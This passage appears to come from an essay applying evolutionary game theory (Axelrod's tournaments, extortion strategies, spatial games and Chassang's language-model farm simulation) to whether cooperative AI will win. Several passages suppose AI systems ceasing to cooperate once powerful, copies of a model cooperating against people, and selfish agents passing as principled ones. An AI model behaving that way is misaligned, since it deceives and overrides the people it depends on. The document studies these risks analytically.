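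Matches in the second tournament lasted 151 rounds on average. With Axelrod's payoffs and matches of that length, the earlier calculation shows that tit-for-tat players do better than constant defectors even if they make up only about one in 300 players. So the tournament's design came close to guaranteeing that some form of reciprocity would beat constant defection. The tournament could still show which kind of reciprocity does well against a varied field.

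Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. Another 31% went to a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which plays much like tit-for-tat but can escape cycles of retaliation. With different random numbers, Borufsen's program might have won Axelrod's original tournament, and several decades of popular writing about cooperation might have focused on it instead of tit-for-tat.

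The mix of programs also helped tit-for-tat. Programs cooperated in 75% of their moves, and Knight and colleagues point out that entrants already knew the results of the first tournament, so many wrote programs to resemble tit-for-tat or do well alongside it. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, the best of the original entries, Borufsen's program, came 16th. Researchers had trained most of the top strategies by automated search, and these strategies exploited weaker opponents.

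Mistakes are another problem for tit-for-tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns exploiting each other until another accident happens. In an endless match with rare errors, they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes and average 2.25 points a round instead of 3, no better than two players tossing coins. In a rerun of the original field with a 1% error rate, tit-for-tat lost first place and finished behind Borufsen's program, which came 10th. Knight and colleagues concede that this is a little unfair to the entrants, many of whom would have written more forgiving programs if they had known about the errors.

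The game theorist Ken Binmore argued in the 1990s that people concluded far too much from tit-for-tat's success, since it depended on which programs others happened to enter. Game theorists had also known since the 1950s that a long enough repeated game has an enormous number of equilibria, a result called the folk theorem. These equilibria include full cooperation, constant defection and many lopsided arrangements in between, so repetition makes cooperation possible without making it the expected outcome. That seems mathematically right to me, and it is a serious problem for anyone who argues that an AI will cooperate with us because it will deal with us repeatedly.

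Even in a population that already plays tit-for-tat, cooperation is less secure than the condition $w > c/b$ suggests. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum showed in 1987 that when the future matters enough, no pure strategy, meaning one without random choices, can resist every mixture of invaders. Suppose $b = 3$, $c = 1$ and $w = 0.9$, and a few players use a suspicious version of tit-for-tat, which opens with a defection. Tit-for-tat and the suspicious version take turns retaliating, and tit-for-tat earns about 8.9 per match. A more patient strategy that retaliates only after two defections in a row keeps cooperating after the first one and earns 17. The two strategies earn the same against everyone else here, so the patient one becomes more common relative to tit-for-tat.

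Unconditional cooperators can also multiply by chance, because among tit-for-tat players they do exactly as well as everyone else. A rare defector earns 30 against each unconditional cooperator and 3 against each tit-for-tat player. Once unconditional cooperators exceed about 63% of the population, the defector earns more on average than the 20 that cooperators get.

### Extortion

In Axelrod's tournaments, cooperation and fairness went together. Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that players can also cooperate without sharing the gains fairly. One player can choose a strategy that rewards the other for cooperating while taking most of the gains, and the other player can't change the ratio in which they share them.

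The extortioner needs to remember only the previous round. Under Axelrod's payoffs, mutual defection gives each player 1 point, and a player's surplus is its score minus 1. The extortioner aims for three times the opponent's surplus. After each round, it subtracts three times the opponent's surplus from its own and divides the result by 26. It then adds 1 if it just cooperated, or 0 if it just defected, to get its probability of cooperating in the next round.

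| Last round | Extortioner's surplus | Opponent's surplus | Own minus 3 × opponent's | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a short proof that an extortioner can keep its average surplus at three times its opponent's over a long match, whatever the opponent does. The extortioner's strategy is designed so that the expected change in its chance of cooperating is proportional to its own surplus minus three times the opponent's. Because that chance must stay between 0 and 1, its changes average out to zero over a long match, and so does the difference between the extortioner's surplus and three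 times the opponent's.

The opponent's best reply is to cooperate every time. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds and averages 3.73, while the opponent averages 1.91. That is less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation but more than the 1 from mutual defection. An opponent that only adjusts its play to raise its own score ends up cooperating every time, as it did in all of Press and Dyson's numerical experiments.

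An opponent who understands the extortion can refuse to go along with it, which lowers both players' scores, and hope that the extortioner will settle for less. Refusing is pointless if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch". A longer memory doesn't help the opponent either. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same mathematical family as the extortionate strategies, with the ratio set to 1.

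A strategy that wins individual matches can still lose out in a population, although Press and Dyson's title suggests that extortion should do well in evolution. Adami and Hintze (2012) point out in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* that a successful strategy increasingly meets copies of itself. When two extortioners meet, each earns only the payoff for mutual defection.

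Adami and Hintze's main example is a related strategy that fixes the opponent's score at 2. In every match against Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one, it wins by 2.45 to 2. But Pavlov players earn 3 against each other, while score-fixing players earn only 2 against each other. Under the replicator equation, Pavlov drives the score-fixing players to extinction from every starting mix that Adami and Hintze tried. Simulations with 1,024 individuals had broadly the same result.

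In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) found that extortion gives way to generous strategies, which cooperate fully with anyone who cooperates and punish defection only mildly. When cooperation fails, a generous player falls further below the cooperative payoff than its opponent does. This generosity must be limited for the strategy to last. In a population of 100, selection can't replace a generous strategy of this family if the opponent's shortfall is at least 51% of the generous player's.

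In simulations with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, populations of 100 that began with extortion moved towards generosity. When Stewart and Plotkin allowed every strategy with a one-round memory, populations that weren't very small spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than expected by chance. Hilbe and colleagues instead emphasize the success of strategies like Pavlov, but they too found that extortion prevails only in very small populations. In larger ones, extortion can help cooperation evolve, because extortioners can spread by drift in a population of defectors and then be replaced by Pavlov.

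These replies are convincing for a single large population, but they depend on extortioners having to play each other. Adami and Hintze show that score-fixing players can beat constant defectors if they recognize each other by a tag, cooperate with each other, and start as more than 20% of the population. This advantage lasts at least until rivals learn to fake the tag.

Hilbe and colleagues remove the problem by letting two populations play against each other, such as hosts and the microbes living inside them. Neither can extort the other if both adapt at a similar speed, but if the microbes adapt much faster, they keep adjusting to whatever their hosts do, and the hosts evolve extortion. In one simulation, the slower population ended up with more than 90% of the surplus.

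People can also lose out in such an arrangement. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the matches were long enough and the subjects knew they were playing a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones, and by the end more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. Once the subjects had learned how to play, they cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, so measuring only how often they cooperated would have missed the difference in earnings.

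### Fair division and the source of the correlation

Assortment can also enter a model through what looks like a minor technical adjustment. In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), Skyrms tried to explain why people tend to divide things equally. In his model, two players each demand a share of a cake without consulting each other. If the demands total no more than the whole cake, both players get what they demanded. Otherwise, they get nothing. In the simplest version, modest players demand a third, fair players a half and greedy players two thirds.

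Let $m$ and $g$ be the shares of modest and greedy players. With random pairing, a modest player always gets $1/3$, a fair player averages $\tfrac12(1-g)$ and a greedy player averages $\tfrac23 m$. A population of fair players is stable because each gets $1/2$, while a greedy newcomer would get nothing and a modest one only $1/3$. But a population that is half modest and half greedy is also stable, even though it wastes a third of the cake on average. Both types average $1/3$, while a fair newcomer would average only $1/4$.

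In numerical solutions of the replicator equation, about 72% of all possible starting mixes lead to equal division and about 28% lead to the greedy and modest mixture. If we also assume that every starting mix is equally probable, equal division is the more likely outcome but far from inevitable.

Skyrms then let players meet their own type slightly more often than chance, using the same rule as for $r$ above. In a mixture of greedy and modest players, greedy players break even when they meet a modest partner half of the time, so $(1-r)m = \tfrac12$. A fair newcomer then meets a greedy player with probability $(1-r)g = \tfrac12 - r$ and averages

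$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 + r\right) = \tfrac14 + \tfrac{r}{2}.$$

This exceeds $1/3$ when $r$ is above $1/6$. At $r = 0.2$, the value Skyrms used, fair players can invade the mixture, and almost every population with all three types ends in equal division.

D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, ask why anyone should expect individuals to meet others with the same strategy more often than random pairing would produce. Skyrms had suggested that organisms which don't disperse far tend to meet their own kind. That may hold for genetically inherited strategies, but there is no evidence that people inherit a strategy for dividing cakes. Skyrms also wanted the explanation to cover cultural change and learning, where it is less obvious that people with the same strategy should tend to meet.

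If players can influence whom they meet, only the fair ones have a reason to seek out their own type. Modest players get a third from anybody, and greedy players do best by avoiding each other. When D'Arms and colleagues simulated this with a correlation of 0.2 for fair players alone, the mixture of greedy and modest players became stable again. When greedy players also avoided each other to the same degree, the mixture's basin of attraction grew by about 67%, and a penalty for being choosy enlarged it by roughly another 13%. They acknowledge that the size of the penalty was arbitrary, but a larger one enlarges the basin further.

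Skyrms has a reasonable defence, since he presented the model only as "a beginning of an explanation of the origin of our concept of justice", and equal division has the larger basin of attraction even without correlation. Equal division is also stable under any dynamics in which strategies with higher payoffs spread, so that part of the explanation doesn't depend on genes. In the Tanner lecture, he adds that different social contracts have evolved in different circumstances, and that existing ones are "not altogether admirable". In *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice*, J. McKenzie Alexander replies to D'Arms and colleagues and defends this kind of explanation with a spatial model of the same game, in which location can explain why similar strategies meet.

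D'Arms and colleagues have the stronger argument about correlation, though. Although equal division is stable whatever the details, its near-certain success depends on them. Giving all three types the same correlation looks neutral, but it removes the only rival outcome.

### Asking what supplies the repetition or the assortment

Anyone who argues that cooperative AI will win should therefore answer the question that D'Arms and colleagues put to Skyrms: what supplies the repetition or the assortment? They should also ask whether that source would persist if one party became far more powerful than the other, which biologists seldom need to consider.

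In the repeated game, let $b_A$ be what party A gains from its partner's help and $c_A$ what A loses by helping in return. Against a tit-for-tat partner, A does better by cooperating than by always defecting if $w\,b_A > c_A$. The other party's version of this condition must also hold.

Suppose a person and an AI system trade help that lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3, with $w = 0.9$. Both conditions hold, since $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ is more than 1. If the system becomes so capable that the person's help is worth only 1.1 to it, its condition fails, since $0.9 \times 1.1 = 0.99$ is less than 1. The person still has reason to cooperate and can still retaliate by withdrawing help, but the system no longer loses enough from that for the threat to work. A system that could disable or replace the person could also reduce $w$ to zero at any time.

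Copies of one AI model may deal with each other often, which could make assortment, $r$, very high among them. That would favour cooperation between the copies, but they might cooperate against people. People could counter this by directing their support at aligned systems, as in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, but only while they control resources the systems need and can tell a helpful system from one that imitates helpfulness.

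Cooperation might also survive a large difference in power, but on bad terms for the weaker side. In the two-population model of Hilbe and colleagues, the slower side wins because it holds to its strategy while the other adapts. This result may not favour humans over fast-learning machines, since an AI system could be fast and still keep its terms fixed. People would then cooperate because it was their best available reply, and an observer who counted cooperative acts would report that cooperation had won.

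## Changing the dynamics to see whether the conclusion survives

A payoff table shows what each player earns, but not how those earnings change anyone's behaviour. For that, a model needs an update rule, an assumption about how individuals change type, for example by copying a more successful neighbour. The replicator equation assumes one such rule, along with an infinitely large, well-mixed population. An argument that cooperative AI will win, or lose, depends on these assumptions unless other reasonable ones lead to the same conclusion. Modellers check this with robustness analysis, in which they change a model's assumptions one at a time to see whether the result still holds, and results about cooperation often do not.

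### Nowak and May's grid

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May put a Prisoner's Dilemma on a square grid, where each square holds a player who always cooperates or always defects. In every round, players meet their eight neighbours and, for technical convenience, themselves. Two cooperators get 1 each, a defector gets 1.85 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. Each square then takes the strategy of the highest-scoring player among its current owner and the eight neighbours.

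Players in this game have no memory, so they can't retaliate, and in a well-mixed population defectors would take over. On the grid, cooperators and defectors both survived in constantly shifting patterns. The textbook chapter *Part III. Spatial interactions on a grid* puts the share of cooperators at about 0.318 from most starting positions.

Cooperators survive because they gain ground along straight borders, even though defectors gain ground at corners. Along a straight border, a defector touches three cooperators and scores 3 × 1.85 = 5.55. The cooperator opposite touches three defectors and scores 6, so the defector switches to cooperation. A defector at the corner of a block of defectors touches five cooperators and scores 9.25. This beats even the 9 of a cooperator surrounded by cooperators, so all the corner defector's neighbours copy it.

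In this game, every player updates at the same instant. Huberman and Glance objected in their 1993 paper, *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, that social groups seldom have a global clock. They reran the game on a 99 × 99 grid of cooperators with a single defector in the centre. When everyone updated together, they got the elaborate symmetrical pattern that Nowak and May had published. When at most one player updated at a time, with everything else unchanged, the whole grid was defecting within about a hundred generations. The same happened whenever the starting grid contained at least one defector.

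Timing matters because cooperators on an edge have to advance together. If only one advances, the defectors on either side of it now touch four cooperators and score 7.4. The best cooperator nearby scores 7, so the lone cooperator turns back into a defector at its next update. A lone defector that advances into the cooperators' territory touches five cooperators, scores 9.25 and spreads.

Huberman and Glance also tried asynchronous updating with delayed information, where players act on out-of-date scores. Cooperation returned, and it increased with the length of the delay.

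Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 with *More Spatial Games*, which varied the timing, the amount of chance in the update rule and the shape of the grid. Cooperators did not generally need synchronized updates to survive, and later work also found that they could survive when players updated one at a time with some randomness. The arithmetic above suggests why the original case was so fragile. If a defector gets 1.5 from a cooperator instead of 1.85, the defectors beside a lone advancing cooperator score 6, which is less than 7, and a lone advancing defector scores 7.5, which is less than 9. Cooperators then gain ground along a straight edge even if players update one at a time. Huberman and Glance were right about the case they tested, but that case didn't show that space is useless to cooperators.

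*More Spatial Games* also shows that, on a grid, the strategy with the higher average payoff can decline steadily towards extinction, which cannot happen under the replicator equation. Players copy only those nearby, so players deep inside a cluster raise their type's average without converting anybody. This result matters for arguments about which type will win.

Real populations probably fall between updating all at once and updating one member at a time. Saif and Gade (2009), in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates*, studied models in which part of the population updates at each step, and found evidence of an abrupt switch between the two outcomes. If the switch is abrupt, a small error about timing could change a model's answer completely.

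The effect doesn't always go in the same direction. In the Snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. According to EvoLudo, a website of interactive tutorials on evolutionary games, well-mixed players at one setting cooperate 30% of the time, while players on a grid who all update at once cooperate only about 10% of the time. When players on the grid update one at a time, they cooperate more than well-mixed players do. Whether local interaction helps cooperative AI would therefore depend on the game and the update schedule. The right schedule for AI isn't obvious, since a company can replace every copy of a model overnight while its competitors release theirs months apart.

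### Whether people copy successful neighbours

Both sides of the 1993 dispute assumed that players copy whoever scores highest nearby. Experimenters have since tested this assumption by seating people at computers and connecting them in artificial networks.

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest such test, with 1,229 students from 42 high schools in Aragón, Spain. Of these, 625 played on a 25 × 25 grid with four neighbours each. The other 604 played on an uneven network where people had between 2 and 16 neighbours, a structure that had especially favoured cooperation in simulations. With each neighbour, a student earned 7 for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. Each round, students chose a single action to play with all their neighbours,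 then saw what those neighbours had done and earned.

Cooperation followed almost the same curve in both networks, starting at around 60%, quickly dropping to about 40% and then settling near 30%. In a second phase, the researchers reshuffled everyone's neighbours each round, and cooperation was low from the start. The comparison between phases is weakened by the fact that the same students had just played 51 rounds and learned what to expect.

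The individual decisions are further evidence about the copying rule. Students' next choices could be predicted from how many neighbours had cooperated and whether they themselves had just cooperated, but not from the payoff differences they saw around them. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had too. Those who had defected responded little to their neighbours' cooperation, or were even slightly less likely to cooperate when more neighbours had. Researchers call this moody conditional cooperation. Four of the same researchers had already modelled this behaviour, in place of the usual imitation, in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012). Their model predicted that the network would make no difference, but it did not predict the slow decline.

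Smaller experiments had suggested the same conclusion. Earlier studies had found much less cooperation than theory predicted when Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed the choices of 400 people in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*. Some participants played on fixed grids, and others had neighbours who changed after every interaction.

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues thought that most of these experiments had used values for which theory doesn't predict that networks help. Under the rule in Nowak's list, networks help only if the benefit-to-cost ratio $b/c$ is greater than the number of neighbours $k$. One earlier experiment, for example, had used a ratio of 3 with four neighbours, so cooperation should have failed there.

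Researchers arranged people on a ring, where cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, 4 or 6. In a laboratory at Yale, 109 students played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and a ratio of 6. Cooperation held steady on a fixed ring but declined when the researchers shuffled positions every round. A larger online experiment, with 1,163 participants in 48 sessions of 15 rounds, combined each ratio with 2, 4 or 6 neighbours. The ratio exceeded the number of neighbours in only three of the nine combinations. In those three, cooperation levelled off after an initial drop, cooperators formed clusters, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. In the other six, cooperation kept declining. Shuffling the players stopped cooperation from stabilising even when the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours.

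The disagreement with Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues remains, because their experiment did meet the condition. For a general Prisoner's Dilemma, the number to compare with $k$ is

$$\frac{T + R - P - S}{T + P - R - S},$$

where $R$ is the payoff for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $T$ for defecting against a cooperator and $S$ for cooperating with a defector. The Spanish payoffs give 17/3, or about 5.7, which is more than the four neighbours on the grid and the average of about three on the uneven network. Rand and colleagues answer that the experiment ran each network only once, which yields just two independent observations, and that high-school students may have experimented more than adults. That is a fair criticism of the conclusion that networks don't matter. It is less damaging to the finding about payoffs, which draws on many thousands of individual decisions.

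In theory, more experimentation raises the required ratio, because a cooperator who defects for no particular reason can break up a cluster. On Rand's rings, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated still switched to defection 5.1% of the time when the condition held and 14.1% when it didn't. At 5.1%, the ratio has to exceed 3.35 with two neighbours and 4.99 with four, and it does in all three favourable combinations.

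The formula was derived from copying successful neighbours, but other rules lead to the same condition, so its success in predicting people's behaviour doesn't show that they copy. With four neighbours, cooperating costs 40 points in total. If the benefit is 60, a single cooperating neighbour more than repays that, whereas at a benefit of 40 one only covers the cost. People who keep cooperating as long as they don't lose money by it would therefore respond to the same threshold, as Rand and colleagues point out. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* simulates players who learn from rewards. With two neighbours, these players cooperated more on a fixed network than on a shuffled one at a ratio of 6 but not at a ratio of 2, much like the human subjects. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) reviews four experiments with at least 100 players each and also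 reports that subjects did not imitate neighbours who did better.

So the formula can predict well even when its account of behaviour is wrong. That may be good enough for designing another ring experiment with people, but relying on it for AI agents is risky because they may follow some other rule. Han, Battu and colleagues (2024), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, repeated Rand's design with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, telling the models to pretend to be human. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time in the larger groups, whatever the ratio and the number of neighbours. GPT-4 did respond to favourable ratios on sparse rings, but in the long version of the game it cooperated more with shuffled partners than with fixed ones, the reverse of what people did. The rule had fitted over a thousand people but failed on these models, the first language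 models that researchers tried it on. Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

### The farming game under the replicator equation

Chassang studies one alignment question using three kinds of dynamics: a replicator equation, a finite population with repeated mutations, and a simulation in which a language model makes the decisions. The results partly differ.

In his beer-brewing game, every barley farm meets a random hops farm each period, and if both agree to trade, each gets one unit of beer. Each farm sends a share $s$ of its beer to humans and invests the rest. Some farms die each period, and the survivors win the vacant farms with a probability proportional to their investment. A vacant farm inherits the principles of the farm that wins it.

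A type's fitness is the amount of beer it can expect to invest,

$$f(x,\mu) = \bigl(1-s(x)\bigr) \times \Pr(\text{type } x \text{ and its partner both agree to trade}),$$

where $\mu$ describes the current mix of types. If $\mu(x)$ is the share of type $x$ and $\bar f$ the average fitness, the replicator equation is

$$\frac{d\mu(x)}{dt} = \mu(x)\,\frac{f(x,\mu)-\bar f(\mu)}{\bar f(\mu)}.$$

The extra division by $\bar f$ reflects the fixed number of vacant farms. It changes how fast shares move but not in which direction.

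Simple altruists, who share with humans and trade with everyone, always lose to selfish farms, because both kinds trade equally often but an altruist invests only $1-s$ of its beer. Altruists can enforce sharing by refusing to trade with farms that don't share. If only a few farms are selfish, they then find no partners and die out. But no farm checks whether its partners enforce this rule, so a farm that shares and trades with anyone does as well as the enforcers. Its descendants can accumulate, and once enforcers are scarce, selfish farms can return.

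A rule against trading with farms that don't enforce would itself go unenforced. Chassang proves that every finite series of such rules has this problem. No farm makes its partners follow the highest-level rule that anyone in the population follows, so a mutant that drops it loses no trades and may gain some. The mutant's share relative to its parent type never falls back, so the population can't return to its former state. An all-selfish population, by contrast, repels every rare mutant.

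His solution is a rule that refers to itself. Norm enforcers share with humans and refuse to trade with any farm whose principles are weaker than their own in any respect, including this rule. Suppose that a small share $\epsilon$ of such a population mutates into some other type. The mutants can trade only with each other, so their fitness is at most $\epsilon$. Norm enforcers meet their own kind with probability $1-\epsilon$ and invest $1-s$ of the beer. They do better than the mutants if

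$$(1-s)(1-\epsilon) > \epsilon, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \epsilon < \frac{1-s}{2-s}.$$

Any invasion below that size dies out, so the population is evolutionarily stable, meaning it can return to its former state after a single small invasion by another type.

If norm enforcers send half of their beer to humans ($s = 0.5$), selfish farms have the advantage once they make up more than a third of the population, and norm enforcers disappear. This threshold is 47% at $s = 0.1$ and only 9% at $s = 0.9$, so the more beer norm enforcers give to humans, the fewer selfish farms it takes to displace them. The threshold never reaches one half, because selfish farms that trade only among themselves keep all of their beer.

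### The same game with repeated mutations

Evolutionary stability concerns one small disturbance in an infinitely large population. In a finite population that keeps mutating, chance will eventually carry selfish farms past the threshold. Chance can also bring enforcers back, so the long-run outcome depends on which shift is more likely. A state is stochastically stable if a finite population with repeated but very rare mutations still occupies it in the long run.

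Let a population of $N$ farms contain $k$ selfish ones and $N-k$ norm enforcers. At each step one farm dies and one new farm appears. From the fitnesses above, Chassang finds that the chance of losing a selfish farm, divided by the chance of gaining one, is

$$\frac{d_k}{b_k} = (1-s)\,\frac{N-k}{k}.$$

Without the factor $1-s$, the two sides would be mirror images. A standard formula for such step-by-step processes turns these ratios into the chance that a single selfish mutant takes over a population of enforcers:

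$$\varphi_{S|E} = \frac{1}{\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}\binom{N-1}{j}(1-s)^j} = \frac{1}{(2-s)^{N-1}}.$$

The chance that a single enforcer takes over a selfish population is this number multiplied by all $N-1$ of the ratios. The fractions $(N-k)/k$ cancel out, leaving one factor of $1-s$ per step:

$$\varphi_{E|S} = \left(\frac{1-s}{2-s}\right)^{N-1}.$$

If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the population spends nearly all its time in one of the two pure states. The share of time that belongs to enforcers is

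$$\frac{\varphi_{E|S}}{\varphi_{E|S}+\varphi_{S|E}} = \frac{1}{1+(1-s)^{-(N-1)}},$$

which is always less than $(1-s)^{N-1}$. With 10 farms and $s = 0.5$, the enforcers' share is 1/513, or about 0.2%. The type that the replicator equation certified as stable is almost never there in the long run, and a larger population makes this worse.

But "the long run" can be very long. With 10 farms, a selfish mutant has about a 2.6% chance of taking over. With 50 farms, the same formula gives about 1 in 400 million. If mutations really were rare, a population of 50 norm enforcers would last an enormous number of generations before it collapsed. Chassang suggests that stochastic stability may be a better guide to the medium run than evolutionary stability, but for populations of this size the formula describes the very distant future. The one-third threshold seems more informative, since frequent mutations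 can push a population past it without unusual luck.

Chassang also uses the analysis to design a better type, the pragmatic norm enforcer. Ordinary norm enforcers do badly in a minority because they keep sharing and refusing trade when this no longer protects them. Pragmatic norm enforcers behave selfishly when in a minority, start refusing to trade with other types once they make up some share of at least one half, and start sharing only at a larger majority. With suitable thresholds, they never do worse than selfish farms, whatever the population mix, so a mutation in their favour is at least as likely to succeed as one against them. They therefore occupy the population at least half of the time in the long run.

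That minimum can be far too cautious. In one of Chassang's numerical examples, pragmatic farms refuse other types once they make up 50% of the population, start sharing at 85% and share fully, at $s = 0.5$, from 95%. With those thresholds in the two-type model with 10 farms, pragmatic farms have a long-run share of about 99%, compared with 0.2% for ordinary norm enforcers.

Under this strategy, nobody sends humans any beer in a population that is 80% pragmatic. The strategy suspends the principle in order to protect it, so the people the principle should benefit have to wait until the pragmatists have won.

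### Letting a language model run the farms

The simulation starts with 100 farms with the same constitution, a short list of principles in plain English. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna makes every decision. In each of 100 rounds, a farm chooses between two seeds with different yields, decides whether to trade after learning about its partner's constitution, and divides its beer between humans and expansion. Forty farms then change hands.

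Constitutions also change from round to round. For each farm, the model has a 25% chance of rewriting one principle from scratch, using only what happened to that farm in the last round. Every farm then revises its whole constitution. The constitution can hold up to ten principles and is the farm's only memory of which seeds grow well.

Chassang ran the model ten times with each of four starting constitutions. Under the altruist constitution, farms must return at least half of their beer to humans and avoid rotten seeds. The enforcer constitution also bars them from trading with anyone who doesn't commit to returning 40%. The norm-enforcer constitution also requires them to reject partners who aren't selective about their own partners. The pragmatic version relaxes its trading rules when the population's average return to humans falls below 40%.

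| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

The theory predicted the ranking correctly. Altruism eroded fastest, enforcement slowed the decline, and the pragmatic constitution did best throughout. It also did best in every variant Chassang tried with other models. Ten runs with the open-weights model Qwen3-8B gave 16.9%, 25.2%, 27.1% and 34.4%, in the same order as the table.

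The difference between simple and norm enforcers is much less certain, although it is the theory's sharpest distinction, between an unstable type and a stable one. Norm enforcers sent humans a larger share of the beer, but so many trades failed that humans received almost the same amount as from simple enforcers. In one variant with gpt-5-mini, which was run only once, norm enforcers did worse, with 26.0% against 28.5% for simple enforcers.

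Alignment declined under every constitution. By rounds 80 to 100, it had fallen to about 6% for the altruists and both kinds of unconditional enforcer, though it stayed higher for pragmatic farms. Few farms became openly selfish. Instead, promises to humans weakened, became conditional or were replaced by notes about seeds. Farms also kept refusing trades, to their own disadvantage, after they had largely stopped sharing and the refusals no longer served their purpose.

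Selection may not be the main reason for the decline. A random rewrite can change any of the ten slots, so in each round a farm has a 2.5% chance (a quarter of a tenth) of losing its original sharing rule. Even if investment had no effect on who won new farms, half of all lineages would lose that rule within about 27 rounds, and about 92% would lose it within 100, unless a later revision restored it. In the Price equation, this loss belongs to the transmission term, which the replicator equation sets to zero. Chassang chose high rates of death and mutation to save money on the simulations. A run that gave vacant farms to random owners would show how much of the decline remained without selection.

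The same concern applies to the ranking. The altruist constitution mentions returns to humans in one principle, the two unconditional enforcer constitutions in two, and the pragmatic one in three. A farm that loses one of several such principles still has the others. Some of the apparent benefit of enforcement could therefore come from repetition in the text, and a constitution that stated the sharing rule three times without restricting trade would be a useful comparison. Also, the pragmatic farms return 30% to humans even when their partner makes no commitment, whereas those in the theorem return nothing while they are in a minority.

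Chassang acknowledges that the model makes strong assumptions, the most important being that farms can see each other's constitutions. Suppose instead that a selfish farm passes for a norm enforcer with probability $m$. When selfish farms are rare, each earns about $m$, since it keeps all the beer from every trade it gets. Each norm enforcer earns $1-s$, so norm enforcers are vulnerable to even the smallest invasion if $m > 1-s$. Selfish farms therefore have to fool their partners more than half of the time at $s = 0.5$, but only a little more than a fifth of the time at $s = 0.8$. A published constitution helps only if someone can check that the agent follows it, and Chassang doubts that outsiders could do this without access to companies' internal information.

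He also considers equal mutation rates optimistic, because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it. In the two-type model, if a norm is $m$ times as likely to be lost as recovered, the long-run odds of finding it fall by a factor of $m$. For the 10 pragmatic farms above, a factor of 100 would reduce the 99% to about 49%.

Refusing to trade is also a threat only while farms need each other. Chassang concedes that this kind of enforcement couldn't work if production became concentrated in a few integrated firms. In his model, each new farm inherits a complete set of principles from a single owner. But he thinks AI agents may already be spreading ideas to one another without copying themselves, and if so, the shares in his equation would measure the wrong thing.

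## Checking what reproduces and what is inherited among AI systems

Farms reproduce in Chassang's game, but it is much less obvious what reproduces among real AI systems. Anyone who applies a replicator equation to AI has to say what the population consists of and what its members pass on.

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three minimal conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that matter. These conditions don't require genes, so selection can act on software. The replicator equation also assumes that offspring are always the same type as their parents and that the population is large enough for chance effects to average out.

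### Candidates for the individual

| Candidate | How it multiplies | What it passes on | Why members differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy of a model | A user or company starts another copy | All its weights | Different instructions and situations |
| Model family | A developer builds the next version | Some mix of weights, data and methods | Deliberate redesign |
| Training recipe | Engineers reuse it and rivals imitate it | The method, without the weights | Engineers' changes |
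| Prompt or written constitution | People or agents copy the text | The wording | Edits |
| Idea | People or agents repeat it | The content | Rewording and misunderstanding |

Running copies of one model reproduce almost perfectly, which leaves selection almost no variation to act on. Model families differ a great deal, but there are so few of them that a lawsuit or a lucky product launch can affect their success more than average payoff does. Recipes, prompts and ideas pass between competitors, so they can spread even as the system they came from disappears. Behaviours within a single training run also become more or less common, but they may not follow a replicator equation.

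Whether cooperative AI is winning can depend on whether we count running copies, model families or training recipes. Suppose there are two model families with 1,000 running copies each, and only one family is cooperative. Its owner cuts the price, and customers start 3,000 more copies. Cooperative AI now makes up 80% of running copies but still 50% of families. If the rival then adopts the cooperative family's training recipe for its next version, that recipe's share of the recipes used for new versions rises to 100%, although the rival's old copies keep running and behave as before.

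### The case for selfish AI

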